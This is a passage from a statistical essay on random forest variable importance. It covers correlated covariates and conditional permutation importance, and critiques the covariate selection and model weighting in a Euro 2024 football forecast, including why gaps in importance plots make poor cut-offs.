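Conditional importance performed less well than in 2008. With mtry at 3 or 8, it ranked $x_5$ and $x_6$ above $x_1$ and $x_2$, although all four have equally large coefficients, and the scores of $x_5$ and $x_6$ varied widely. Nicodemus and colleagues suspected that their larger trees caused the variation. They computed the conditional scores on 500 observations per data set because the full 2,000 took too long.

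They mainly argued that the right score depends on its use. In a genetic study, neighbouring markers on a chromosome are correlated, so a high score for a marker with no effect can still lead researchers to the causal variant nearby. They preferred conditional importance for small studies that aim to separate influential covariates from their correlates. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, similarly call the marginal behaviour "not outright wrong". In their example, clean floors in hospitals are correlated with correct diagnoses because hospitals with high standards have both clean floors and well-trained staff. Floor cleanliness would help a forecaster only if they had no data on training.

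### The 2020 revision

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe a continuum between marginal importance, what a covariate contributes on its own, and partial importance, what it adds to all the others. A company that can use only one of two new screening tests for a disease should compare their marginal importance. If it will combine the chosen test with an established one, it should compare what each new test adds to the established test. Covariate selection resembles the second case, except that the forecaster has not yet decided which covariates to treat as established.

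They also found four faults in how the party package computed conditional importance. It was slow, it failed to detect curved relations between numerical covariates, its choice of conditioning covariates depended heavily on sample size, and its scores were unstable. The last two faults come largely from step 1. By default, party conditioned on every covariate whose test of association with $X_j$ gave a p-value below 0.8, and 80 percent of unrelated covariates meet that condition by chance. With 390 rows, a correlation of about 0.013 is enough to bring the p-value below 0.8.

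Their package, permimp, chooses the conditioning covariates separately for each tree. It first turns every covariate into categories at the tree's cut-points, which lets it detect curved relations, and by default it conditions on a covariate only if the p-value is below 0.05. On the peptide data, permimp was on average more than ten times as fast as party, and in simulations its scores were more stable.

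Debeer and Strobl repeated the 2008 design with 200 and 1,000 observations and several levels of correlation. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, conditional importance ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_5$ and $x_6$ with 200 observations and below them with 1,000. The direction of the distortion that remains therefore depends on the sample size, which may help explain why the 2008 and 2010 studies disagreed. In a noisier design, where the covariates explained half of the variance, the difference between marginal and conditional importance was less clear with 200 observations than with 1,000. The football data have 195 matches and a very noisy outcome, so conditional importance may correct less there than the 2008 results suggest.

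They conclude that no single threshold is correct and recommend computing the scores at several, including one that gives the purely marginal score. If a covariate's rank falls as the conditioning becomes stricter, part of its marginal score probably comes from its correlation with the other covariates.

### Impossible combinations

A more basic objection to ordinary shuffling is that it creates impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The examples in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) include retired children and people who left high school before they were born.

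Shuffling one of two correlated covariates can create combinations of values that don't occur in the data. A tree predicts the outcome for such a case by grouping it with observations that may resemble it in one covariate but differ greatly in the other. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the effect with 200 observations whose outcome depended only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed $x_1$. In the empty regions, where one covariate was high and the other low, they also changed with $x_2$. Shuffling moved many observations into those regions, so the irrelevant $x_2$ appeared important.

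In a larger simulation with 2,000 observations, random forests ranked two correlated covariates above three independent ones with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20 percent larger. Linear regression ranked them correctly on the same data because the true relation was linear, so the fitted line remained accurate in regions without data. The distortion thus requires both correlated covariates and a flexible model, and both are present when a random forest is fitted to football data.

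Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives that avoid the empty regions, such as drawing new values of $X_j$ that fit the other covariates, or removing $X_j$ and fitting the model again. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$, the first of these gives a score of

$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid Z),$$

and the rise in error after removing $X_j$ is about half as large. The variance in the formula is what remains of $X_j$ when the other covariates are known. If another covariate is nearly a copy of $X_j$, almost nothing remains and the score is close to zero however much the shared signal matters. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this underestimation just as concerning as the errors from impossible combinations.

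### Two ratings of the same strength

The underestimation can be the more damaging fault when selecting covariates. Suppose a forecaster has two ratings of team strength, A and B, that correlate at 0.95. The other two candidates, days of rest and distance travelled, are unrelated to the ratings and to each other. All the variables are normally distributed with variance 1, and each rating correlates at 0.4 with the outcome.

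For two covariates that correlate at *c* with each other and at τ with the outcome, Gregorutti and colleagues derive an ideal marginal importance of

$$I = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2 .$$

The fraction is the regression coefficient, 0.4/1.95 = 0.205, which is small because the regression splits the effect between the two ratings. Each rating therefore scores 0.084. Given B, only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of the variance of A remains, so the conditional score is 0.0975 × 0.084 = 0.008. A covariate unrelated to the others scores 2τ² with or without conditioning.

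| Covariate | Correlation with outcome | Marginal importance | Conditional importance | Either score after dropping B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating A | 0.40 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.320 |
| Rating B | 0.40 | 0.084 | 0.008 | – |
| Days of rest | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Distance travelled | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

A forecaster who keeps the three covariates with the highest marginal scores chooses rest and ratings A and B, which explain 25 percent of the variance in the outcome. Replacing B with distance travelled would raise this to 27 percent, because B adds almost no information to A, while distance has a lower marginal score but adds information that the other covariates lack.

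Conditional importance leads to a worse mistake. Its scores fall from 0.045 for distance travelled to 0.008 for the next covariate, and a forecaster who takes this gap as the cutoff drops both ratings. The two remaining covariates explain 11 percent of the variance, compared with 28 percent for all four. Each low score correctly measures how little one rating adds when the other is kept, so the scores do not justify removing both.

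With only B removed, A has the highest recomputed score, 0.320. Each score depends on which other covariates are present, so a single ranking cannot identify the best subset.

Correlation lowers the marginal scores in this example, but it raised them in the 2008 simulation. That simulation fixed the coefficients, so stronger correlation made each covariate a better predictor on its own, and the forest relied too much on covariates that stood in for others. The formula instead fixes how well each rating predicts on its own. As the ratings become more alike, they share more of the same information, so each scores lower. Gregorutti and colleagues found that the average scores of real forests on simulated data followed the formula.

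More copies make the marginal scores fall further. For *p* covariates that all correlate with each other at *c*, the denominator becomes 1 − *c* + *pc*. Five such ratings would score 0.014 each, less than a third of the score for distance travelled, so the forecaster could drop all five even when using marginal importance.

The forecaster can change which covariates to shuffle or leave in the model. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing all the covariates correlated with $X_j$ while computing its score. Ratings A and B would then each score 0.320, and the forecaster would again keep both. If the forecaster instead shuffles the two ratings together, so that each team receives both values from the same other team, the pair gets a joint score of 0.33. This shows that team strength matters more than rest, and the forecaster can then choose one rating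 to represent team strength.

Another approach tests how much of a covariate's score comes from the others. Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, predict one covariate from the rest and put only the unexplained part into the forest. They developed the method for kidney transplants, where donor quality had the second-highest importance for patients' survival but better kidneys tend to go to patients with a better prognosis. They warn against using it to compare several covariates, because two covariates that both lose importance may share information with each other, or each may share different information with a third.

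Gregorutti and colleagues recommend removing the lowest-scoring covariate, fitting a new forest, recomputing the scores and repeating. They compared this with removing covariates in the order of a single initial ranking, using satellite data with 4,435 observations and 36 covariates in four strongly correlated groups of nine. When only five covariates remained, the out-of-bag error rate was 13 percent with recomputed scores and 48 percent with the single ranking. In all 100 runs, the single ranking left one of the four groups out of its top ten. In five simulations, however, the two procedures had similar errors when the number of covariates was not restricted, so recomputing the scores matters most when the forecaster wants a short list.

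## A forecast that went from 21 covariates to eight

Groll and colleagues chose the covariates for their forecast of the 2024 European championship from a single importance ranking. They fitted a conditional inference forest to all the past matches in their data and kept the eight covariates with the highest scores. They then compared models with 21 and eight covariates on the same matches, all before the tournament. Zeileis (2024) published the winning probabilities and described the covariates in *Forecasting the UEFA Euro 2024 with a machine learning ensemble* a few days before the opening match, and the full paper followed in October. The choice of covariates was therefore influenced by the results of the five earlier tournaments but not by those of 2024.

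### How much 195 matches reveal about teams

The tournaments of 2004, 2008 and 2012 had 31 matches each, and those of 2016 and 2020 had 51 each. These 195 matches contain only 96 distinct team records. Of the 21 candidate covariates, 20 have a single value per record, and the other indicates whether a match belongs to the group stage.

One group from the 2020 championship shows how the values repeat. On the forecasters' scale of historic ability, France was at 0.275, Portugal at 0.258, Germany at 0.225 and Hungary at −0.295. The four teams played six matches against each other, which gives six differences in ability, but three of those differences determine the rest. For example, France is 0.570 above Hungary and Portugal is 0.553 above Hungary, so France must be 0.017 above Portugal. Over all five tournaments, 91 differences determine a covariate's values in all 195 matches.

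This repetition can mislead because some chance influences, such as an injured striker or a well-organised defence, affect all of a team's matches in a tournament, so playing more matches does not average them out. Greece won the 2004 title although it was 34th in the world ranking and the German state betting agency had quoted odds of 45 on it. Its coach happened to be German. That coincidence recurs in the data for each of Greece's matches and can look like repeated evidence that foreign coaches help, although it comes from one team in one tournament.

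A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose each team supplies *m* rows per tournament, and the unexplained parts of its goals in those rows correlate at ρ. Then *n* rows carry about as much information on a team-level covariate as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent rows. Here *n* is 390 and *m* averages 4.1. At a correlation of 0.1 the data are worth about 300 independent rows, at 0.3 about 200, and at 1 only 96. The formula ignores the opponent's part in each row, so these figures are only a guide.

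Even 96 may be too high for covariates that change slowly. France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain took part in all five tournaments, and their populations changed little between them. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019* (Groll, Ley and colleagues, 2019) used 15 covariates with data from only two past World Cups.

### The cut after the eighth bar

The 21 candidates came from the forecast for the previous championship. Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020*, had collected 17 ordinary covariates and added four from separate statistical models. In 2024 the forecasters fitted a conditional inference forest with mtry = 4 to all five tournaments and plotted the permutation importance of each covariate. They kept the top eight:

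| Rank | Covariate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bookmaker ability | Team strength implied by the odds on the tournament winner |
| 2 | Market value | Average estimated transfer value of the players, on a log scale |
| 3 | Historic ability | Team strength estimated from eight years of international matches |
| 4 | Average player rating | Mean rating of the squad, from club and international matches |
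| 5 | Champions League players | Players whose clubs reached the latest Champions League semi-finals |
| 6 | World ranking | Official FIFA rank |
| 7 | UEFA points | Five years of results of the country's clubs in European competitions |
| 8 | GDP per capita | National wealth, on a log scale |

Three of the eight covariates are outputs of other models. To estimate bookmaker ability, the forecasters removed the profit margin from the odds and averaged across bookmakers. They then searched for the team strengths that reproduced these probabilities in simulated tournaments, which separates a team's strength from its luck in the draw. Historic ability comes from a Poisson model in which a match from three years ago counts half as much as one from today, and a World Cup match counts four times as much as a friendly. The player ratings come from a regression that relates the goal difference in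 each stretch of a match to the players on the pitch at the time.

The cut removed the other 13 covariates. Five described the squad: its average age, the sizes of its largest and second-largest groups of club teammates, the number of players at foreign clubs and the number at Europa League semi-finalists. The other eight were the number of missing key players, the coach's age, the coach's nationality, the country's population, its league's places in European competitions, whether the team was a host, whether it was a neighbour of one, and whether the match belonged to the group stage.

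Groll and colleagues justified the cut mainly by pointing to a "clear cut-off" in the bar plot after the eighth covariate. They gave no threshold for how large such a gap must be, and a gap can arise by chance. They describe shuffling values across all the tournaments, which corresponds to marginal importance. Several of the leading covariates measure team strength in different ways, so correlation between them may distort the scores.

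They also pointed to the earlier analysis, where some covariates had already seemed of little use. In 2021, Groll and colleagues had ranked the covariates with the same kind of forest on the 144 matches from 2004 to 2016. Their discussion named the same eight covariates in a different order. Market value came first, and UEFA points seemed more informative than the world ranking, the reverse of the later order. The agreement on the eight is weaker support than it looks, because all 144 matches are among the 195 used in 2024.

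Finally, they argued that some of the dropped covariates, such as the coach's nationality, very probably had no relevant effect on performance. Such an argument needs no match data, so it would be a good reason to drop a covariate before looking at any ranking. But it does not justify dropping the host indicator, because home advantage is plausible. Before 2020, when organisers spread the matches across Europe, these tournaments had only six host teams in total. A covariate that matters for six teams out of 96 can hardly get a high importance score, whatever its real effect. Dropping it may have done little harm to the forecast, because the odds on a host should already reflect its home advantage and the forecasters' calculation assigned any such advantage to the team's ability.

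The forecasters had also done some selection before the list reached 21. They had three versions of the squad rating (the mean, the median and the mean of the best eleven players), which correlated above 0.98, and kept the mean because it did slightly better while they were tuning their 2021 models. The market values for the 2004 tournament date from after it, because the website that supplies them has no archive from before October 2004. They may partly reflect how the teams played there, which would make market value look more predictive than it was.

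### Comparing the two lists

To compare the lists, Groll and colleagues predicted each tournament with models fitted to the other four. They used a lasso, extreme gradient boosting (XGBoost) and a conditional inference forest. The lasso here is a regression that predicts the logarithm of a team's expected goals as a weighted sum of the covariates. XGBoost grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by those before it. They used two versions of the conditional inference forest, one with mtry fixed by the square-root rule and one with mtry tuned on the training data.

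The table gives the main results, with the classification rate converted into the number of correctly predicted matches. "Probability of actual outcome" is the average probability the model gave to what happened. Higher values are better for this measure and the number of correct outcomes, and lower values are better for the other three.

| Model | Covariates | Error in goals | Error in goal difference | Probability of actual outcome | Correct outcomes | RPS |
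|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 21 | 0.8602 | 1.1857 | 0.3865 | 94 | 0.2058 |
| Lasso | 8 | 0.8550 | 1.1796 | 0.3983 | 95 | 0.2028 |
| Forest, mtry = 4 | 21 | 0.8671 | 1.1697 | 0.3959 | 95 | 0.2030 |
| Forest, mtry = 2 | 8 | 0.8752 | 1.1794 | 0.3990 | 94 | 0.2038 |
| Forest, tuned | 21 | 0.8660 | 1.1735 | 0.3912 | 96 | 0.2035 |
| Forest, tuned | 8 | 0.8686 | 1.1669 | 0.3996 | 95 | 0.2016 |
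| XGBoost | 21 | 0.8799 | 1.1970 | 0.3737 | 95 | 0.2109 |
| XGBoost | 8 | 0.8713 | 1.1968 | 0.3738 | 93 | 0.2105 |

Groll and colleagues conclude that the shorter list leads to better results overall. The RPS improved by 0.0030 for the lasso and by 0.0019 for the tuned forest, barely changed for XGBoost, and got slightly worse for the forest with fixed mtry. But the number of correctly predicted outcomes fell for three of the four models, including the tuned forest, which went from 96 to 95. It rose only for the lasso, from 94 to 95.

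The shorter list does better in 13 of the 20 comparisons in the table. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give at least 13 heads about 13 percent of the time, and these comparisons are far from independent, since they all use the same matches and each model's five scores come from the same predictions. Four of the 13 are on the average probability assigned to the actual outcome, a measure that rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that a win, draw and loss have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects an average of 0.38 by stating those probabilities, but 0.5 by declaring the win certain. Without that measure, the shorter list does better in nine of 16 comparisons.

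The forest's gain also depends on which versions are compared. With 21 covariates, the fixed forest had a better RPS (0.2030) than the tuned one (0.2035). The best forest with eight covariates improved on the best with 21 by 0.0014. Comparing the two fixed forests cannot isolate the effect of dropping covariates, because mtry also differs between them.

The lasso improved the most, which is surprising because it can already set the coefficients of useless covariates to zero. But in each round it had only 144 to 164 matches for identifying those covariates. Shortening the list did some of this selection in advance, partly using information from the tournament that the lasso was then used to predict.

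### Which choices the cross-validation repeated

When the 2020 championship was the one to predict, the forecasters used only the four tournaments from 2004 to 2016 to fit the models and to set the lasso's penalty, the forest's mtry and most of XGBoost's settings. They then predicted the 51 matches of 2020. But they had chosen the eight covariates with a forest fitted to all five tournaments, so those 51 results had already influenced which covariates the models could use.

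| Choice | Data behind it | Repeated for each left-out tournament? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso penalty | Four training tournaments | Yes |
| mtry in the tuned forest | Four training tournaments | Yes |
| XGBoost settings, apart from a fixed learning rate | Four training tournaments | Yes |
| The eight covariates | All five tournaments | No |
| Tuned mtry instead of fixed mtry | Scores on all five tournaments | No |
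| Weights of the combined model | Scores on all five tournaments | No |

To choose the covariates anew in each round of cross-validation, the forecasters would have needed five bar plots, one for each set of four training tournaments, and might have ended up with five different lists. The cross-validation would then have tested their method of choosing covariates by cutting at a visible gap in the plot. Instead, it tested a single list that they had already chosen using the results of the held-out tournaments.

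The choice of a tuned forest is easier to overlook. Groll and colleagues set mtry properly within each round, but they preferred the tuned version to the fixed one because it had scored better across all five tournaments with the short list. But with all 21 covariates, the fixed version did better on three of the five measures.

### The weights of the combined model

The final forecast is a weighted average of the expected goals from the lasso, the forest and XGBoost, with weights that sum to one. If the lasso predicts 1.4 goals and the forest 1.6, weights of 0.15 for the lasso, 0.85 for the forest and zero for XGBoost give 0.15 × 1.4 + 0.85 × 1.6 = 1.57 goals.

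To find the weights, the forecasters tried all 231 combinations in steps of 0.05. They scored each one on the cross-validated predictions for all 195 matches, using the RPS, the number of correct outcomes and the average probability predicted for the actual outcome. They rescaled each measure so that the worst combination received 0 and the best 100, then averaged the three. The table shows six of their ten best combinations.

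| Lasso | Forest | XGBoost | Probability of actual outcome | Correct outcomes | RPS | Average rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.3994 | 96 | 0.2015 | 91.46 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.3988 | 96 | 0.2019 | 89.15 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.3920 | 97 | 0.2032 | 83.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.3995 | 95 | 0.2015 | 83.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.3994 | 95 | 0.2015 | 83.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3996 | 95 | 0.2016 | 82.98 |

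The winning combination had weights of 15 percent for the lasso, 85 percent for the forest and zero for XGBoost. Its lead comes almost entirely from one match. The number of correctly predicted outcomes ranged only from 93 to 97 over all 231 combinations, so one match changed the rescaled measure by 25 points and the average by 8.3. Moving the lasso's weight to 10 or 20 percent leaves the RPS unchanged to four decimals but loses one correct prediction, which lowers the average by about that amount.

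Nothing about football explains why a weight of 0.15 should be better than the weights on either side. As the weights change, the probabilities change smoothly, but the most likely outcome switches abruptly in matches where two outcomes are nearly level. At 0.15, the forecast happened to be correct for one more of these matches. The second-best mixture was close to the reverse, with 65 percent for the lasso and 35 percent for the forest, which also suggests that 195 matches are too few to determine the weights with any precision.

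The combined model predicted 96 outcomes correctly, against 95 for the forest alone, and had an RPS of 0.2015, against 0.2016. The forest alone gave the actual outcomes a slightly higher average probability and had a slightly smaller error in goal difference. These scores provide little reason to prefer the combined model.

### The bookmakers as a benchmark

Groll and colleagues also scored the bookmakers on the same matches. They converted the odds on a win, draw and loss into probabilities by taking the inverse of each and rescaling the three to sum to one. The bookmakers predicted 101 outcomes correctly, five more than the combined model. Their RPS was 0.1973, which was 0.0042 lower than the combined model's. That difference is about twice the improvement the tuned forest gained from the shorter list.

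The comparison favours the bookmakers in one respect, because they set the odds for each match shortly before it and can account for injuries and results from earlier in the tournament. The forecasters fixed their covariates before the opening match. Their model also depends on the bookmakers, since its most important covariate comes from the bookmakers' odds on the tournament winner.

Groll and colleagues observe that almost all their models did slightly better on match outcomes in 2024 than in the 2021 analysis. The fixed forest with mtry = 4 had an RPS of 0.213 on 144 matches in 2021 and 0.2030 on 195 matches in 2024. It still used all 21 covariates in 2024, so most of the forest's improvement came without dropping any. The bookmakers also improved, from 0.203 to 0.1973, which implies an average of about 0.18 on the 51 matches of the 2020 championship. Those matches were evidently easier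 to predict, and adding them to the evaluation improved the average for models and bookmakers alike.

### The final model

For the forecast, the forecasters refitted the lasso and the forest to all five tournaments. Ten-fold cross-validation over mtry values from 1 to 4 selected 1, so each split in the final forest used a single randomly drawn covariate. Such a forest depends heavily on which covariates it is given. With all 21, 62 percent of the draws would have produced one of the 13 that the forecasters dropped. The ranking used to choose the covariates came from a forest with mtry = 4, where each split could use the best of four randomly drawn covariates.

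The final lasso used only five of the eight covariates:

| Covariate | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Bookmaker ability | 0.4037 |
| Market value | 0.0943 |
| GDP per capita | 0.0876 |
| Champions League players | 0.0162 |
| World ranking | −0.0017 |
| UEFA points | 0 |
| Average player rating | 0 |
| Historic ability | 0 |

The intercept was 0.1308, so two teams with identical covariates would each have exp(0.1308) = 1.14 expected goals. When Portugal played Hungary in 2020, Portugal was 0.446 ahead in bookmaker ability and 32 places higher in the world ranking. These two differences alone raise Portugal's expected goals to exp(0.1308 + 0.4037 × 0.446 + 0.0017 × 32) = 1.44 and lower Hungary's to 0.90.

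Groll and colleagues were surprised that the lasso discarded historic ability and the average player rating, which the forest had ranked third and fourth. The two results are compatible, because a covariate that overlaps with others can have high marginal importance, while the lasso tends to drop a covariate that adds little to those already in the regression. For future work, the forecasters suggested a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. They argued that all eight covariates had already passed a selection and should help. That argument relies on the bar plot, and the lasso's zeros are a reason to doubt that the forecast needed all eight.

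GDP per capita was the last covariate above the cut, but Groll and colleagues count it among the more important ones in the combined model, after bookmaker ability and market value. They computed the second ranking on the training data and measured importance in absolute errors, so the two rankings are not directly comparable.

After 100,000 simulated tournaments, the model gave France a 19.2 percent chance of the title, England 16.7 percent and Germany 13.7 percent. The bookmakers had England ahead of France, at 20.5 percent to 17.6 percent. *Football meets machine learning* (Zeileis, 2026) describes the group's forecast for the 2026 World Cup, which used a random forest with the group's main strength measures and "a broad range" of other covariates. The group trained the forest on both World Cups and European championships from 2006 to 2024.

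## Why a visible gap in the importance plot is a poor rule

The football forecasters followed a common habit when they made their cut after the eighth bar. In *ggRandomForests*, a tutorial for an R package that plots random forests, Ehrlinger (2015) ranks 13 covariates by their importance in predicting house prices in 506 districts of Boston. The share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms stand out from the rest by "a sizable difference", and Ehrlinger advises readers to concentrate on at least these two.

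The argument for cutting at such a gap has three premises:

1. The candidates are a mixture of real covariates, which have high scores, and noise covariates, which have low ones.
2. A gap separates the scores of the two groups.
3. The gap in the plot is that gap.

### Weak covariates fill the gap

Noise covariates do form a group if they are independent of the others, since their scores average zero. Real covariates have no reason to share a level. Suppose that eight of 21 independent covariates are real, that all have the same variance, and that their effects on goals are in the proportions 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. In an additive model the ideal importance is proportional to the square of the effect:

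| Rank | Effect | Importance | Gap to the next bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 49 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 to 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight gaps, the smallest is between the real covariates and the noise, and the widest is between the two strongest covariates. More data would not help, because the forest that produced these scores has already learned the true effects. A forecaster who cuts at the widest gap keeps one covariate, while one who cuts where the bars seem to level off might keep five or six.

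The gaps also depend on the scale of the plot. If the forecaster plotted the square roots of these scores, all eight gaps would be equal. Correlation makes the groups even harder to tell apart, because a noise covariate that is correlated with a real one can get a high marginal score.

### Gaps in sorted noise

Sorted importance scores have gaps even when every covariate is noise. Suppose the 21 scores are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The scores then behave like the lifetimes of 21 light bulbs that fail at random. While *k* bulbs are still burning, the wait for the next failure is exponential with mean 1/*k*, so the gap below the *k*-th largest score is too. On average, the largest score exceeds the second largest by 1, and the second largest exceeds the third by 1/2.

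The average heights of the sorted bars are 3.65, 2.65, 2.15, 1.81 and 1.56 for the first five, 0.93 for the ninth and 0.63 for the twelfth. A plot with these heights drops steeply and then flattens, so it looks like a few important covariates followed by noise.

Chance also creates apparent cut-offs along the slope. Each gap has a probability of $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 percent, of being at least twice its expected size. The gaps are independent, so the probability that this happens to at least one of the eight gaps after positions 5 to 12 is

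$$1-(1-e^{-2})^8 \approx 0.69 .$$

If the gap after the eighth bar were twice the expected size, importance would fall from about 1.18 to 0.93, or roughly a fifth of the bar's height. All eight positions count because the forecaster chooses where to cut after seeing the plot, and would have accepted a clear gap after the sixth or eleventh bar just as readily.

Real importance scores are not exponentially distributed, because the scores of noise covariates scatter around zero. Scores from the same forest are also not independent, so the 69 percent is an illustration, not an estimate for the football data. But the steep start does not depend on the exponential distribution. Among 21 draws from a normal distribution, the two largest are on average 0.45 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.12 for neighbours near the middle.

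### Trees, settings and error measures

A forest grown with a different random seed gives somewhat different importance bars on the same data. The variance from this source is inversely proportional to the number of trees, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many trees. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, note that importance scores generally need far more trees to stabilize than predictions do. If several covariates are nearly identical, a tree's choice among them is arbitrary. The choice may have little effect on the predictions, but it determines which covariate receives the importance. Breiman and Cutler wrote in their early documentation, quoted in the same paper, that they sometimes ran 5,000 trees to get stable importance scores when there were many variables.

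Wang, Yang and Luo (2016), in *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance*, measured the effect of the seed on 19 data sets. They computed each ranking ten times from forests of 20,000 trees, changing only the seed. They compared two rankings by averaging the overlap between their top-one lists, their top-two lists and so on, so that identical rankings score 1. Permutation importance scored 0.991 on a voting data set with 16 covariates and 232 cases, which is about as much disagreement as one swap between the 14th and 15th places. It scored 0.967 on the sonar data, which have 60 covariates, and 0.73 on an artificial data set with 500. The seed is therefore probably a minor problem for 21 covariates and several thousand trees, although goals are much harder to predict than the voting outcome, which the forest predicted with 97 percent accuracy.

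Mtry had little effect on how well repeated runs agreed, but it can change the ranking they agree on. According to Wang and colleagues, Okun and Priisalu found that forests with different values of mtry could be similarly accurate but produce only weakly correlated rankings. A small mtry gives weak covariates more chances to be used, because the strong ones are often missing from the random draw at each split. The football ranking came from a forest with mtry = 4, and another value might have put the gap elsewhere.

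The choice of error measure also affects the importance plot. Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, tracked two measures on breast cancer data as the forest grew. The share of misclassified patients still fluctuated after 20,000 trees, while the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, was stable. A case changes the misclassification rate only when its predicted class changes, so importance scores computed from that rate change in jumps. Squared error in goals avoids the jumps, but it counts a miss of three goals nine times as heavily as a miss of one, so a few lopsided matches can strongly influence the bars.

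### Rankings from other samples

Growing more trees cannot remove the variation that comes from which matches are in the data. Calle and Urrea, in *Letter to the editor* (2011), showed on one real and one simulated data set that ranks from permutation importance are "unstable to small perturbations of the dataset". The real data set covered bladder cancer recurrence and had 723 covariates, and they perturbed it by leaving out a tenth of the cases. Ranks from impurity importance were more stable. Nicodemus ran a similar test on simulated data with 90 percent subsamples and found that ranks from permutation importance were more stable.

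Stability alone would not be a reason to prefer impurity importance, because its bias towards covariates with many cut-points hardly changes when a tenth of the data is missing.

Wang and colleagues also compared rankings from repeated runs on a single training set with rankings from the ten training sets of a ten-fold cross-validation, each of which lacks a different tenth of the data. The rankings from different training sets generally agreed with one another less well than those from repeated runs.

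Leaving out a tenth is a mild test, because the samples are still nearly the same. If a score behaves like an average over *n* independent observations with variance σ², its variance between fresh samples is σ²/*n*. The variance of the difference between the score on 90 percent of the data and the score on all of them is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{0.9n}-\frac{1}{n}\right)\approx 0.11\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

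so the standard deviation is only a third of that between fresh samples. A ranking that already changes under this test would change more with new data.

Ishwaran and Lu's method allows for the difference in sample size:

1. Draw *b* of the *n* observations without replacement, grow a new forest on them, and record each covariate's importance.
2. Repeat this, for example 100 times.
3. Multiply the variance of each covariate's scores by *b*/*n* to estimate the variance of its score on the full data.
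4. Add and subtract 1.64 standard errors from the original score for a 90 percent confidence interval.

In 12 regression simulations with 250 observations and 20 covariates, the 90 percent intervals for importance contained the target value 92 percent of the time on average when each subsample had about 63 observations. The intervals for covariates with little or no importance tended to be too wide, which makes a false selection less likely.

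By the same rule, each subsample of the football data would contain about 52 of the 195 matches. But the method assumes independent observations, and matches in the same tournament share teams. The forecaster could instead leave out one whole tournament at a time, but this gives only five rankings, and any two of them are based on three of the same tournaments. The forecaster can therefore estimate only roughly how much the gap after the eighth bar would vary.

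*Moral Distress, Moral Resilience, and Organizational Factors in Predicting Consideration of Leaving*, a study of nurses in isolation wards, shows how wide the variation can be beside a visible gap. It reports importance over 25 forests, each scored on data held out from its training. The score is the fall in AUC, the probability that the forest ranks a nurse who has considered leaving above one who has not. The four highest-ranked covariates were:

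| Covariate | Mean importance | Standard deviation over 25 fits | Fits with positive importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with moral adversity | 0.037 | 0.019 | 24 |
| Distress over harm to patients' interests | 0.021 | 0.015 | 24 |
| Objective social support | 0.006 | 0.006 | 20 |
| Moral integrity | 0.006 | 0.007 | 19 |

A reader of the averages would probably cut after the second bar, where importance falls from 0.021 to 0.006. That gap of 0.015 equals the second covariate's standard deviation. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the second covariate would fall below the third in about 18 percent of single fits, and many lower-ranked covariates could also overtake it. The average over 25 fits is more reliable, but a forecaster who grows one forest has only the scores from a single fit.

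The same resampling can produce confidence intervals for the ranks. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, recommends this in the talk *Simple Bootstrap and Simulation Approaches to Quantifying Reliability of High-Dimensional Feature Selection* as a way to show researchers how hard selection is. If a covariate's interval ran from 4th to 15th place, the data would not be enough to tell whether it belonged above or below a cut after the eighth bar. Harrell also warns that researchers who limit false discoveries tend to forget the real covariates they miss.

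### When a top group is stable

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, prove a condition under which repeated runs select the same top *k* covariates. Let covariate *i* belong above the cut and covariate *j* below it, with mean scores $\mu_i > \mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. If the scores are independent and

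$$\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2 \le \varepsilon_{ij}\,(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2 ,$$

then *i* scores higher than *j* with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_{ij}$. The whole top group is the same with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the $\varepsilon_{ij}$ over all pairs across the cut.

The second bar in the nurses' data fails even the condition for a single pair. The summed variances of the second and third covariates are 0.000261 and the squared gap is 0.000225, so $\varepsilon_{ij}$ would have to be at least 1.16, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

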